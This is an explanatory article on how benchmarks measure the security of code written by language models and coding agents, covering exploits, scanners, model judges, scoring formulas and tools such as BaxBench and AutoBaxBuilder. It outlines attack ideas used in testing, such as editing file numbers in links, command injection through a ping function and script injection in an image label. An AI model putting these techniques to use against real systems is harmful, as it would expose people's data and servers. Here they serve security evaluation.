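# Measuring the Security of AI-Written Software: Can Secure-by-Default Code Generation Be Evaluated?

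## What does it mean to test the security of AI-written software?

AI-written software is software for which language models write most of the code, at people's request. Testing its security means finding out whether someone can make a program do what its owner meant to forbid, such as handing over private records or running a stranger's commands. Programmers have tested one another's software this way for decades. But when a model writes the code, the people who asked for the program may never read it, and the same request can produce a different program each time. Testers therefore usually want to know how often a model's programs withstand attack, and they treat any single program as a sample.

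### A service that works and leaks

Suppose the owner of a small business asks a model to write a file-sharing service where customers can log in, upload documents and download them later. The service numbers every file, and each customer's page shows links to that customer's own files. The owner tries the service, finds that it works, and puts it online. Then a customer changes 1040 to 1041 in the browser's address bar and downloads a stranger's tax return. This happens because the download code checks that the customer has logged in but not that the file belongs to them.

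The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software's owner meant to forbid. The rule that customers may not read each other's files counts even though the owner never wrote it down, because the definition in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* covers violations of an "explicit or implicit security policy". CERT/CC is a US centre that coordinates the reporting and repair of such flaws. The edited link is an exploit, an input or sequence of actions that uses a vulnerability and shows that it is real. An ordinary functional test would have missed the problem, because it only checks that a file is unchanged after being uploaded and downloaded again.

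Engineers keep two kinds of public record of these flaws. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) entry describes a class of weakness, while a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entry describes one vulnerability in one product. MITRE, which publishes the CWE catalogue, defines a weakness in its guide *New to CWE* as a condition that could contribute to vulnerabilities under certain circumstances, so code can contain a weakness that no attacker can use. The file-sharing flaw belongs to the class in MITRE's *CWE-639*, where one user reaches another's data by changing the value that identifies it. The entry's example is a page that looks up invoices. Its code blocks SQL injection, an attack that puts database commands into an input field, but displays any invoice whose number the visitor sends, which shows that code can be secure against one class of attack and still be vulnerable to another.

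Real products fail in the same way. NVD's *CVE-2026-42277*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, records that Onyx, an open-source AI platform, let any logged-in user download any other user's uploaded files. Onyx identified files by long codes instead of the consecutive numbers used by the imaginary service, so an attacker had to obtain a code first. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5337* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a simpler attack on a file manager for WordPress websites, in which the attacker changes a number in the download link.

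Today, a coding agent would probably write the imaginary service. A coding agent is a language model with tools to read, write, build and run code over many steps. The software that gives the model its tools, instructions and limits is called a harness; Claude Code and Codex are well-known examples. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts coding tools into six levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a tool suggests the next few words of code and a programmer accepts or rejects them. From level 3 the agent runs commands itself, and at level 4 a person looks only at the finished result. A person then reads the code containing a flaw like the missing ownership check late or not at all.

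A security score also depends on the harness, so it measures the model and harness together. In *SoK*, a review of the field with its own experiments, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini 119 short programming tasks. With a plain prompt, 60.5% of its programs both worked and passed the security tests. Inside the Codex harness, where the model had a file system and a command line, 91.6% did. On whole web applications the gain was much smaller, from 34.2% to 41.8%.

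### Two directions of testing

Most security tests of AI models measure how well a model attacks software, while the owner of the file-sharing service wants to know whether software written by a model is secure. In these attack benchmarks, the designers choose the targets in advance. *CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. An agent receives the code and a short description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extends the task to the whole process of finding, proving and repairing a flaw, with 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects.

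In a secure-code benchmark, by contrast, the designers fix the attacks and the model's program varies. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), for example, had models write the server side of web applications and then ran exploits from security experts against that code.

| | Attacked by people | Attacked by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Conventional security testing: audits, hired attackers, rewards for reported flaws | Attack benchmarks: *CyberGym*, Shi and colleagues |
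| Written by AI | Secure-code benchmarks with exploits from experts: Vero and colleagues | An AI attacker searching programs that a model wrote |

Some tests don't fit neatly into one column. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), five security experts wrote the attacks with the help of an AI agent, so the work falls somewhere between the two lower cells. Other tests of AI-written code have no attacker and rely on a scanner that searches the text of the program for suspicious patterns.

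The lower row is harder to fill. The designer of an attack benchmark starts from a flaw that somebody has already found and checks whether the model reaches the known answer, while the designer of a secure-code benchmark has to prepare attacks on programs that nobody has written yet. An attack that edits the file number in a link works only if the model put the number there, and other models may hide it in a form or use random codes. Vero and colleagues dealt with this by specifying exactly which requests every program must answer and attacking mostly through those. That makes the attacks reusable, but it also settles part of the program's design in advance.

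### Why a security score is an upper bound

One working exploit proves that a program is insecure, but the program may still be insecure however many other attacks fail. If the edited link returns another user's file, the service has a vulnerability. If it returns an error message, the tester has learned only that this attack failed. The service may still accept a file name that reaches outside its storage folder, or store passwords in plain text.

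The same holds for a score over many programs. Take *n* programs, let *S* be the set of those that are truly secure, and let *T* be the set that survive every attack in the test. If each attack succeeds only where a real vulnerability exists, no member of *S* can fail, so *S* lies inside *T* and

|*S*| / *n* ≤ |*T*| / *n*.

The measured security rate is at least as high as the true one. Vero and colleagues claim that their exploits give "a sound upper bound for security".

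How far the measured score exceeds the true share of secure programs depends on which attacks the testers try. Suppose a model writes 100 file-sharing services, all of which work. Changing the file number breaks the security of 45 of them, so the model scores 55%. The testers then add a second attack, using a file name that points outside the storage folder, and it succeeds against 20 of the remaining 55. The score falls to 35%, although the code has not changed. Further attacks can lower the score again but never raise it. Because the scores are only upper bounds, they also can't establish which of two models is more secure. A model that scores 55% may be less secure than one that scores 50% if the attacks miss more of its flaws.

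The argument depends on every hit being a real vulnerability. An exploit that reads a file it should not be able to read easily meets that condition, but a scanner can flag secure code. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, checked their own scanner by hand on 50 completions per programming language. Of the pieces of code it flagged, 96% were insecure, and it caught 79% of the insecure ones. Because such a scanner errs in both directions, the share of code that passes it is an estimate of the share that is secure, not an upper or lower bound. Patir and colleagues draw the contrast more strongly, saying that a scanner's label is a property of the checker, whereas a passed exploit test is a property of the code itself. That is right, but the property is only resistance to the particular attack tested.

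An agent that fails to break a target in an attack benchmark might have succeeded with a larger budget of time, money, tokens or attempts, so its score is a lower bound on what it could do to those targets. Attack benchmarks therefore tend to understate how dangerous an attacker is, just as security tests of a program tend to overstate how safe it is. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or source code in a model's training data, can instead make the score overstate what the agent could do to new targets.

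A program can also pass every security test by doing nothing. Wu and colleagues therefore use the joint pass rate as their headline figure, which is the share of tasks whose code both works and passes every security test. Measuring only the share of working programs that are secure can still mislead, because that share can rise while fewer programs work. When Patir and colleagues told GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini to criticise and revise its own code on the 119 short tasks, the secure share of its working programs rose from 71.3% to 95.8%, but the share of programs that worked fell from 84.9% to 59.7%. The joint pass rate fell from 60.5% to 57.1%, which was not a statistically significant change. In one case the model replaced an encryption method with a stronger one, and the rest of the system could no longer decrypt the data.

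### Two meanings of "secure by default"

The owner of the file-sharing service asked for uploads and downloads but said nothing about security. For these tests, code is secure by default if it is secure even though the request did not mention security.

"Secure by default" has an older meaning in the software industry. In the *Overview* of their joint guidance, updated in October 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partner agencies apply it to finished products that are safe to use "out of the box", with little or no configuration and at no extra charge. They compare this protection to seatbelts in a new car. In this sense, the phrase describes a requirement for the settings manufacturers ship to customers. A file-sharing service partly meets it if new uploads start out private, but that setting protects nobody if the code lacks the ownership check. A product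 can also ship with all files public even though its code enforces every permission correctly.

The guidance treats secure by default as one form of "secure by design", in which security is a goal before development starts. For coding agents the two differ, because somebody has to state the security requirements and in everyday use often nobody does. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), a prompt that named the weaknesses under test raised the joint pass rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 56.1% to 68.6%, so the model could evidently write some of the defences it had left out. A benchmark that hints at security in its requests therefore overstates the security of the code that the owner of the file-sharing service would get.

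### From completions to agents

The first systematic study of the question appeared in August 2021, two months after GitHub released a preview of Copilot, a tool that completes code as a programmer types. For *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) wrote 89 unfinished programs, asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each, and obtained 1,689 programs that they could examine. About 40% were vulnerable. The main part of the study used 54 scenarios to cover 18 of the 25 weaknesses that MITRE ranked as most dangerous that year. In that part, 44% of the programs were vulnerable, with about half of those in C and 38% of those in Python. The scenario nearest to the file-sharing service asked for C code to open a file that the user names, but only from a safe folder, and 17 of the 18 completions let the user open files outside that folder.

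The 40% is the share of Copilot's programs that contained the weakness their scenario targeted, but later work often cites it as the share of all Copilot code that is insecure. Pearce and colleagues designed each scenario so that a naive answer could contain a particular weakness, which pushes the figure above what everyday programming would produce. They also lowered the figure by checking each program only for the one CWE its scenario targeted, although they noticed that many files had several, and by giving unfinished code the benefit of the doubt. They judged most programs with a scanner and read the code by hand where the scanner could not assess it. They did not test whether the programs worked or whether an attacker could exploit the flaws.

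Later tests removed these limits one at a time. In December 2023, Bhatt and colleagues at Meta automated the approach with 189 scanner rules for 50 CWEs in eight languages, and found that models suggested vulnerable code 30% of the time on average. The same suite also measured how readily models help with cyberattacks. In November 2024, Ji, Jun and colleagues reviewed a series of such studies in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, and warned that many of the results could not be compared directly because the languages, prompts and checking tools differed. In 2025, Vero and colleagues tested whole applications with real exploits, which broke about half of the programs that worked. In 2026, Wu and colleagues tested six coding agents on 450 tasks that never mention security, and the best agent, Claude Fable 5, reached a joint pass rate of 25.1%. These figures do not form a trend, since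 each test required more than the one before. A completion in 2021 passed if it avoided one weakness in a few lines of code, even if the code didn't work, whereas an agent in 2026 has to produce working code that survives an attack, which takes thousands of lines in the largest tasks.

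## How does a benchmark decide that a piece of code is secure?

Every score in the studies above depends on a security oracle, the procedure that classifies code as vulnerable or not. Most benchmarks use a scanner that analyses the source code, a language model that judges it, or an exploit that attacks the running program. These methods can produce very different results for the same code. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) applied both a scanner and exploits to 28,984 pieces of working code from language models. The scanner classified 48% as secure, while the exploit tests classified only 24% as secure.

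### Static analysis

Static analysis examines source code without running it. To find injection flaws, a scanner marks the places where outside data enters the program, such as a search box, and the operations where that data can do harm, such as a database command. It then traces the routes between them and flags any route with no step that it recognises as making the data safe.

The method needs neither a running program nor an attack, so a tester can apply it to thousands of programs. But the scanner relies on its rules. It raises a false alarm if the programmer cleaned the data with a function the rules don't include, and it misses a flaw if the data takes a route it can't follow. The missing ownership check in the file-sharing service is even harder to detect, because looking up a file by its number is an ordinary operation and a general-purpose scanner has no rule that each file belongs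 to one customer.

Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, has published results from a test of this kind since July 2025. The test gives a model 80 pieces of unfinished code that it can complete either securely or insecurely, and the company's own scanner judges the result. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes five tasks for each combination of four languages (Java, Python, C# and JavaScript) and four weaknesses. A comment in the code explains what the missing function should do, and no prompt mentions security. The models work without tools, so the results may not carry over to coding agents.

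The average pass rate in Veracode's tests hardly changed for a year. In *We Asked 100+ AI Models to Write Code* (2025), 45% of the completions failed and 55% passed. In July 2026, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported an average of 56%. Among the eleven new models, GPT-5.5 scored highest at 68%, six of the others scored between 50% and 53%, and Qwen3.7-max scored lowest at 50%. On 29 October, Veracode (2026) announced its "First Meaningful Gain", an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

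The gain looks smaller when broken down by weakness, as Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, pointed out:

| Weakness | What the code does wrong | Pass rate, July 2026 | Pass rate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | Uses an algorithm that attackers can break | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | Lets input change a database command | 83% | 83.7% |
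| Cross-site scripting | Puts input into a web page, where it can run as code | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | Writes input unfiltered into a log file, where it can forge entries | 12% | 12.6% |

Only the results for cross-site scripting changed noticeably. Programmers can usually prevent such attacks with a standard function that turns the input into harmless text, and many modern web frameworks apply that function automatically. Vonk argues that log injection has no such standard remedy, because somebody has to follow the input through the whole application.

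The table also doesn't match the headline. If each weakness has the same number of tasks, the overall pass rate should be the mean of the four rows, which is 49% for July and 50% for October. That is a gain of about one point, while the headline figures show a gain of six. Vonk noticed the mismatch in the October figures and found no explanation of how Veracode had weighted them. The July release also gives averages of 53%, 51% and 51% for large, medium and small models, and no mix of those groups can average 56%. Veracode may have used different sets of models for different figures. The set did change between the two editions, from 11 models to 18.

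The new record of 73% is also less impressive than the announcement suggests. Veracode gave the previous high as 68%, but a year earlier Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini on its 80 tasks. One task out of 80 is worth 1.25 points, more than the difference between 72% and 73%.

Veracode has a commercial interest in the results. Its July release recommends its own repair tool and several other products, and its October post, according to Vonk, rates a mid-tier model combined with Veracode's scanner above the best model alone. If the same scanner does the scoring, code corrected until the scanner reports no flaws will pass. The flat trend may still be real, but outsiders can't confirm it from the published averages.

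### A language model as judge

Some flaws are hard to demonstrate by attacking the program. For example, a login page that stores passwords with a broken hashing method accepts and rejects the same passwords as a page with a good one, so a test that only logs in and out gives the same result for both. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses language models to judge code for such flaws. Security experts derived its 98 cases from real vulnerabilities in the internal code of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The benchmark runs an exploit when a test can determine whether the code is vulnerable. For weak cryptography, passwords written into the code and information leaks, several models review the code independently and the majority decides. The number of models is always odd to prevent ties.

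A model reviewing code can detect a defence that no scanner rule describes. It might also flag that the file-sharing service never checks whether the customer requesting a file owns it. But no attack on the code tests the model's verdict, so it may accept a check that looks right but fails on one unusual input.

Voting removes only the mistakes that the judges do not share. Suppose three judges are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least two judges misjudge the same program. If they all misjudge the same programs, the majority is right 90% of the time, no better than a single judge. Models trained on much the same public code may well miss the same flaws. A judge could also pass code with flaws that it would itself have written, which would inflate the scores of models from its own family.

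Chen and colleagues keep this risk small by rarely using the panel. Tests decide every case in Python, C, Go and JavaScript, so the panel judges only some of the 53 Java cases.

### A replayed exploit

One of Chen and colleagues' tasks shows how a benchmark can use an exploit to test whether code is secure. The model has to repair a function that passes the name of another computer to the `ping` command to measure the delay on a network connection. The test supplies a name with a second command attached, which creates a randomly named file. If the file exists afterwards, the function has run the attacker's command. Since the test checks only for this file, it accepts any defence that stops the command from running, including one its authors didn't anticipate.

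The verdict still depends on which inputs the test uses. The faulty function puts the computer's name between single quotation marks before passing it to the shell, the program that carries out typed commands. The shell treats a semicolon or line break inside the quotation marks as ordinary text, so a test that used only those characters would make the function look secure. But an attacker can close the quotation mark first and then add a command. Chen and colleagues therefore test semicolons, pipes, backticks, line breaks and several other characters, and test quotation marks separately.

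Yu and colleagues took particular care to check the exploits. They built 145 tasks from 144 recorded vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. In each task, they removed the code that had contained the flaw and asked a model to write a replacement, without mentioning security. The new code has to build, pass functional tests and withstand the exploit. One exploit is a GIF image with a width of zero, which makes an image reader divide by zero if it doesn't check the width.

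An exploit that doesn't work would make every program look secure. Yu and colleagues therefore checked that each exploit succeeded against the original vulnerable code and failed against the official repair. All 145 exploits passed both checks. For each task, a reviewer who had not yet seen the repair also wrote a different secure version, and 143 of these versions passed, so the tests rarely reject secure code for using an unusual defence. Code that refuses every request had to fail the functional tests, and the team strengthened the tests for six tasks to ensure this. In a manual audit, people agreed with 95.7% of the final verdicts.

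These checks make it likely that the exploits work as intended, but a program that passes has resisted only the attacks used to test it. A live attacker, unlike a stored exploit, could adapt to each program.

### When the scanner and the exploit disagree

To make the comparison fair to the scanners, Yu and colleagues ran two established analysis tools, CodeQL and Joern, with rules for the weakness in question, and counted only alarms that involved the code the model had written. All the programs had already passed their functional tests.

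| | Exploit fails | Exploit succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner finds nothing | 5,138 | 8,778 |
| Scanner raises an alarm | 1,901 | 13,167 |

The two oracles disagreed on 36.8% of the programs. In most of these cases, the scanner missed a flaw, such as an off-by-one bounds check. It flagged only 60% of the exploitable programs (a recall of .60). Its alarms were much more reliable, since the exploit succeeded against 87% of the programs the scanner flagged. Some of the remaining 1,901 may also be vulnerable in ways the exploit did not trigger.

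A clean scan, however, was little evidence that a program was secure. The exploit broke 63% of the 13,916 programs in which the scanner found nothing. That share would presumably be lower for everyday code, because every task in this benchmark comes from a place where programmers had already made a serious mistake.

The scanner missed 17% of the original vulnerable versions, which people had written, compared with 40% of the exploitable programs from models. Yu and colleagues had used the original versions to calibrate its rules, which may explain part of the difference. On the models' programs, it also did worse than Bhatt and colleagues' scanner, which caught 79% of the insecure code in a hand-checked sample. However, that sample consisted of short completions, and people judged which were insecure. A scanner's recall on one set of tasks is a poor guide to its recall on another.

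Exploits also miss flaws. For 40 of the tasks, Yu and colleagues wrote three variants of each exploit, for example with the attack text encoded differently. The variants broke 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original. If the same rate held for all the tasks, the share of working programs counted as secure would fall from 24.3% to about 22.5%. This drop is small compared with the scanner's error, but a determined attacker would try much more than three variants of a known attack.

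If the scanner were equally lenient towards all code, it could still be useful for comparisons. Yu and colleagues tested this by ranking 13 methods of choosing which parts of a project to show the model before it writes, once by the scanner's results and once by the exploits' results. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.56, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This means that roughly 17 of the 78 possible pairs of methods were in opposite orders. Methods were ranked higher by the scanner when their code contained things that look like defences, whether or not they stopped the attack.

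The same could happen on a leaderboard of models. In Veracode's July results, six models were within three points of each other, and a scanner that suits one model's coding style slightly better than another's could easily change their order. Yu and colleagues used only one configuration of their scanner. A better one might agree more closely with the exploits, but finding out would require an exploit or a manual check.

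### Counting programs that do not work

An oracle gives a verdict on each program, and the benchmark then has to turn the verdicts into a score. Patir and colleagues use three formulas from an earlier benchmark called CodeGuard+. Suppose a model writes *n* programs for each task. Of these, *c* pass the functional tests, and *s* pass both the functional and the security tests. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, which is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. Then:

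pass@*k* = average over tasks of 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

secure-pass@*k* = average over tasks of 1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

secure@pass-*k* = average over tasks of 1 − C(*c* − *s*, *k*) / C(*c*, *k*)

In the first formula, the fraction is the chance that *k* programs picked at random from the *n* all fail the functional tests. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one works. The second formula gives the chance that at least one both works and is secure. In the third, the *k* programs are picked only from those that work, so it measures security given that the code works. It is undefined for a task where fewer than *k* programs work.

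For *k* = 1, the formulas reduce to *c*/*n*, *s*/*n* and *s*/*c*. If a model writes ten programs for one task, and six work and two of those six are also secure, the scores are 60%, 20% and 33.3%.

A larger *k* makes the model look better. With *k* = 5, the same ten programs give a pass@5 of 100% and a secure-pass@5 of 77.8%. Pass@5 can be a sensible measure of functionality, because a user can try five programs and keep one that works. But the owner of the file-sharing service has no easy way to tell which of five working programs is secure. Secure-pass@1, the joint pass rate, is the relevant figure for somebody who asks once and uses the result.

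The three scores differ in how they treat broken programs. A fourth, the plain share of programs that pass the security tests, doesn't account for whether a program works. Suppose there are 100 tasks with one program each. Ninety programs work, and 25 of those are secure. The other ten do nothing, so every attack on them fails and they pass every security test.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
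| Security-only rate | (25 + 10) / 100 | 35% |
| Joint rate, secure-pass@1 | 25 / 100 | 25% |
| Conditional rate, secure@pass-1 | 25 / 90 | 27.8% |

The security-only rate counts ten useless programs as secure. If the model got worse and another ten of its vulnerable programs stopped doing anything, this rate would rise to 45%. The joint rate would stay at 25%, because the number of usable secure programs would not change. The conditional rate would rise to 31.3%, because fewer programs would work.

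Counting broken code as secure can severely distort results on whole applications. Patir and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, on the web applications of *BaxBench*. Only 12.8% of its applications worked, and 3.8% both worked and withstood the exploits. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, the figures were 52.6% and 34.2%. If every broken application had counted as secure, Qwen2.5-14B would have scored 91%, ahead of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini at 82%, even though it rarely produced a working application. Patir and colleagues avoid security-only rates for this reason.

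Programs can also break in less obvious ways than doing nothing. In one case, a model switched to stronger encryption, and the rest of the system could no longer read the data. When code fails the functional tests, Chen and colleagues give the model the error messages and up to three chances to repair it. They run the security tests only once the code works.

Newer models make this problem smaller on short tasks. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a study in which Ilya Kabanov, of the publisher The Weather Report, gave four recent models 200 tasks from two existing benchmarks. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. When 95% of programs work, broken ones can add at most five points to a security-only score. Only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed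 to provoke. The security company Checkmarx paid for the study and said it had not designed the tests or influenced the conclusions.

Veracode's figures are security-only rates with a weak check on whether the code is usable. The company reports that nearly all the completions compile, but compiling only means the code follows the rules of the language. A function that compiles and returns an empty answer could pass. The published results don't show how often this happens. Kabanov's figures suggest it would be fairly rare with the newest models, though his tasks were different.

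### Weighing flaws by severity and likelihood

All these rates count a flaw that lets a stranger take over the server the same as one that shows a visitor a misleading message. Chen and colleagues correct for this by counting a critical case four times as much as a medium one, and a high-severity case twice as much. There are 34 critical, 49 high and 15 medium cases, so the critical ones are about a third of the cases but carry 55% of the total weight. A model that failed every medium case and passed all the others would lose only 6% of the points. Requests with no security hint also count four times as much as requests with one. Chen and colleagues also publish an unweighted score, which readers who disagree with the weights can use instead.

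Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *From Model to Breach*, also try to account for how likely a flaw is to arise in practice. They start from a request and collect several rewordings of it. For each wording, *P* is the share of the model's valid programs that are vulnerable, and *R* is an estimate of how likely people are to phrase the request that way. Severity comes from CVSS, the industry's standard scale from 0 to 10. The score for the request, which they call Prompt Exposure, is

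Prompt Exposure = max(0, log₂ of the average over wordings of 2^severity × *P* × *R*).

The score uses powers of two, so each extra point of severity doubles a flaw's weight. Without *R*, a flaw of severity 8 scores 8 if every program contains it and 6 if a quarter of them do, because dividing the weight by four lowers the score by two points. A rare, severe flaw can therefore score the same as a mild one that appears in every program. Model Exposure, which scores the model as a whole, averages over many requests in the same way.

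Vallez and colleagues tried this on seven open models, all now old, with 17 requests adapted from the Copilot scenarios of Pearce and colleagues. CodeLlama 70B wrote vulnerable code most often, in 32% of its valid programs, but got the best Model Exposure score, 3.9. Many of its flaws were cross-site scripting, which Vallez and colleagues give a severity of 6.4. CodeLlama 34B had the worst score, 4.9. It more often turned untrusted data back into program objects without checking it. That flaw has a severity of 8.8, so it counts about five times as much as cross-site scripting.

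The reversal is small, only a tenth of a point. Qwen2.5 Coder scored 4.0, with vulnerable code in 18% of its programs. One request, on which all seven models did about equally badly, accounts for roughly half of the sum behind CodeLlama 70B's score. An average that gives so much weight to the worst cases depends heavily on which ones the testers happened to include.

The rewordings were more informative. Vallez and colleagues used two slightly different wordings to ask CodeLlama 34B for a web page that greets the visitor by name. All 50 programs worked, but all 25 from the first wording were vulnerable to cross-site scripting, while none from the second were. The first wording led the model to set up the page template itself and leave out the protection, while the second led it to use a standard function that protects the page automatically. A benchmark that used only one wording could have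 recorded a vulnerability rate of either 0% or 100% for this task.

Both parts of the weighting are rough estimates. Vallez and colleagues assign one typical severity to each class of weakness, although two flaws in the same class can differ greatly in the damage they do, and they acknowledge that recorded vulnerabilities tend to be more serious. Security practitioners often object to treating CVSS as a logarithmic scale of harm, because it is meant to indicate how urgently a flaw needs repair. For *R*, they measure how predictable the prompt's wording is to a language model, which is some evidence that a person might write it but doesn't show how often anyone asks for that kind of program. *P* comes from CodeQL, so a flaw that the scanner misses adds nothing to the score, however severe it is.

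## How do benchmarks attack whole applications written by AI?

A tester can attack a web application without reading its code by sending it requests over the network, as any visitor would. *BaxBench*, the benchmark by Vero and colleagues, tests the backends of model-written web applications this way. The backend, or server side, stores the data and enforces the rules, so the ownership check missing from the file-sharing service would belong there.

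### From a specification to a verdict

Each scenario in *BaxBench* describes one small backend. In ImageTransfer, for example, users upload images and receive links to share. The model gets a short description and a list of endpoints, the addresses to which other programs send requests. The list is in OpenAPI, a standard format for specifying what each request contains and what the response should look like. The prompt also names a framework, a library for building web applications, such as Flask for Python or Gin for Go. The model then writes the whole program in a single reply.

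The benchmark starts the program in a container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer. Functional tests send ordinary requests and check the responses. The experts' exploits then send hostile requests to the same endpoints. In ImageTransfer, one exploit uploads a web page containing a script where the application expects an image.

Every attack enters through an endpoint, but the tests can examine its effects inside the container. They can measure how much memory the program uses, check whether an attack reached a forbidden file, and read the database to find passwords stored as plain text, which an outside visitor would not notice.

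The tests and exploits communicate with the program only through web requests, so they work for any programming language. Vero and colleagues combined 28 scenarios with 14 frameworks in six languages to make 392 tasks. Each scenario has one to four security tests, which cover 13 classes of weakness in all.

In the first results, from 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the highest rate of working programs, at only about 60%. Models did worse in less popular frameworks. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* reports that, on the leaderboard as of 4 October 2026, 86.2% of Claude Opus 4.5's programs worked and 56.1% both worked and withstood the exploits (the joint pass rate). The exploits broke 35% of its working programs, compared with about half on average across the models tested in 2025. With a general reminder to follow security best practices, its joint pass rate rose to 66.1%. Anthropic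 has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so these figures do not cover the newest models.

A model can also score low because the tasks have an unusual format. According to *SecPI* (2026), reasoning models that are good at writing code do very badly on *BaxBench*, perhaps because the benchmark combines OpenAPI specifications with a requirement to write the whole program in one reply. *SecPI* first trained its models on 6,776 tasks in the same style so that it could measure differences in security at all.

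Letting the model work as an agent does not reliably help. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler et al., 2026) compared single replies with the work of agents that could run and test their code. GPT-5's joint pass rate rose from 52% to 59% in the Codex harness, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 70% to 54% in Claude Code. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the harness because the prompts also differed. For single replies, the models received the general security reminder, while the agents were told to write their own tests for correctness and security.

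### Generating the scenarios and tests

Von Arx and colleagues, several of whom also built *BaxBench*, estimate that an expert needs about three hours to create one scenario with its tests and exploits. Published scenarios can also end up in training data, as can tasks made from recorded vulnerabilities. AutoBaxBuilder is their attempt to automate scenario creation. GPT-5 directs the process, and four models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Coder) write sample programs for trying out the tests.

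GPT-5 first creates a new scenario. Given the desired number of endpoints, the names of the existing scenarios and some examples of vulnerabilities, it proposes a backend that would be open to attack if written carelessly, then writes the OpenAPI specification. One proposal was a service that draws badges, the small labels such as "build: passing" that software projects display on their web pages. Each of the four models then wrote a version of the service.

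GPT-5 next writes functional tests. When a program fails one, either the program or the test could be wrong. GPT-5 first repairs the failing programs using only their execution logs, without seeing the test code, which makes it harder to tailor a program to a faulty test. It then reviews how all the programs did on each test and decides whether to change the test or the programs. For example, the first test for the badge service accepted only the exact image code shown in the specification's example. GPT-5 decided that this was too strict because the specification left details such as spacing open. It wrote a new test that accepts any valid image with the right label, value and colour. If no program passes all the final tests, the pipeline drops the scenario.

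In the last step, GPT-5 looks for possible vulnerabilities in the specification and the working programs, and writes an exploit for each. For the badge service, it put a quotation mark in the label, followed by an instruction to run a script when the image loads. If the program copies the label into the image unchanged, the quotation mark ends the label early and the browser treats the rest as an instruction. Qwen3 Coder's program converted the quotation mark into harmless text, so the exploit failed.

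That failure could have meant that the program was secure or that the exploit did not work. To test this, GPT-5 made a vulnerable copy of the program using a general description of cross-site scripting, without access to the exploit. The exploit succeeded against this copy, so the pipeline kept the exploit.

Every exploit must succeed against a vulnerable version of a program and fail against a secure version of the same program. GPT-5 creates the second version by modifying a copy of the original, adding a vulnerability if the original is secure or repairing it if the original is vulnerable. A modified copy that no longer passes the functional tests doesn't count. The pipeline allows about five rounds of revision and discards an average of 1.4 exploits per scenario.

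Yu and colleagues checked their exploits in a similar way, but they had real vulnerable code and the project's official fix to compare. In AutoBaxBuilder, GPT-5 writes the exploit, modifies the program and judges the outcome, so if GPT-5 misidentifies the flaw, an exploit that matches its mistake can still pass.

The check also can't show that an exploit will work on other programs, because both versions come from the same program. In the FrameExtract scenario, one sample program published uploaded files at an address that the specification does not mention. The exploit looked for its dangerous file at that address. It passed the paired check, but it could not succeed against a program without that address, even if that program accepted dangerous files.

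### Stricter exploits on the same programs

To validate the method, von Arx and colleagues kept the 28 *BaxBench* specifications and had AutoBaxBuilder write new functional tests and exploits for them. They then ran the old and new tests on the same programs. GPT-5 had no web search and its training data predated the release of *BaxBench*, so it could not have copied the experts' exploits.

The two sets of functional tests agreed on 80.9% of the programs, but the two sets of exploits agreed less well. Among programs that passed both sets of functional tests, the generated exploits flagged vulnerabilities in more than twice as many as the experts' exploits did. The generated exploits also missed 164 programs that the experts' exploits had caught, out of 2,227.

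Claude Sonnet 4.5's joint pass rate fell from 60% with the experts' tests to 44% with the generated ones, although its code was the same. In both cases 81% of its programs worked, so the share of working programs that an exploit broke rose from about a quarter to almost half. The *BaxBench* score of about 60% was partly a result of weak exploits. Even 44% is probably too high, because each set of exploits finds flaws that the other misses, and a secure program would have to survive both.

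Part of the difference may come from the functional tests, because the 81% of programs that passed the old tests may not be the same ones that passed the new tests. But the generated exploits were clearly more thorough in many scenarios. In 11 of the 28, they tested for the same flaw with more attacks. For ImageTransfer, the experts had uploaded only an HTML page, while AutoBaxBuilder also tried an SVG image, which can contain scripts, once as an SVG and once disguised as a PNG.

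In six scenarios, the generated exploits covered additional classes of weakness. One was FileSearch, a service that searches a folder for files containing a given text. The experts checked whether a user could search outside the permitted folder. AutoBaxBuilder also tried putting an operating-system command into the search text, which works if the program passes that text to a command-line search tool without first making it safe.

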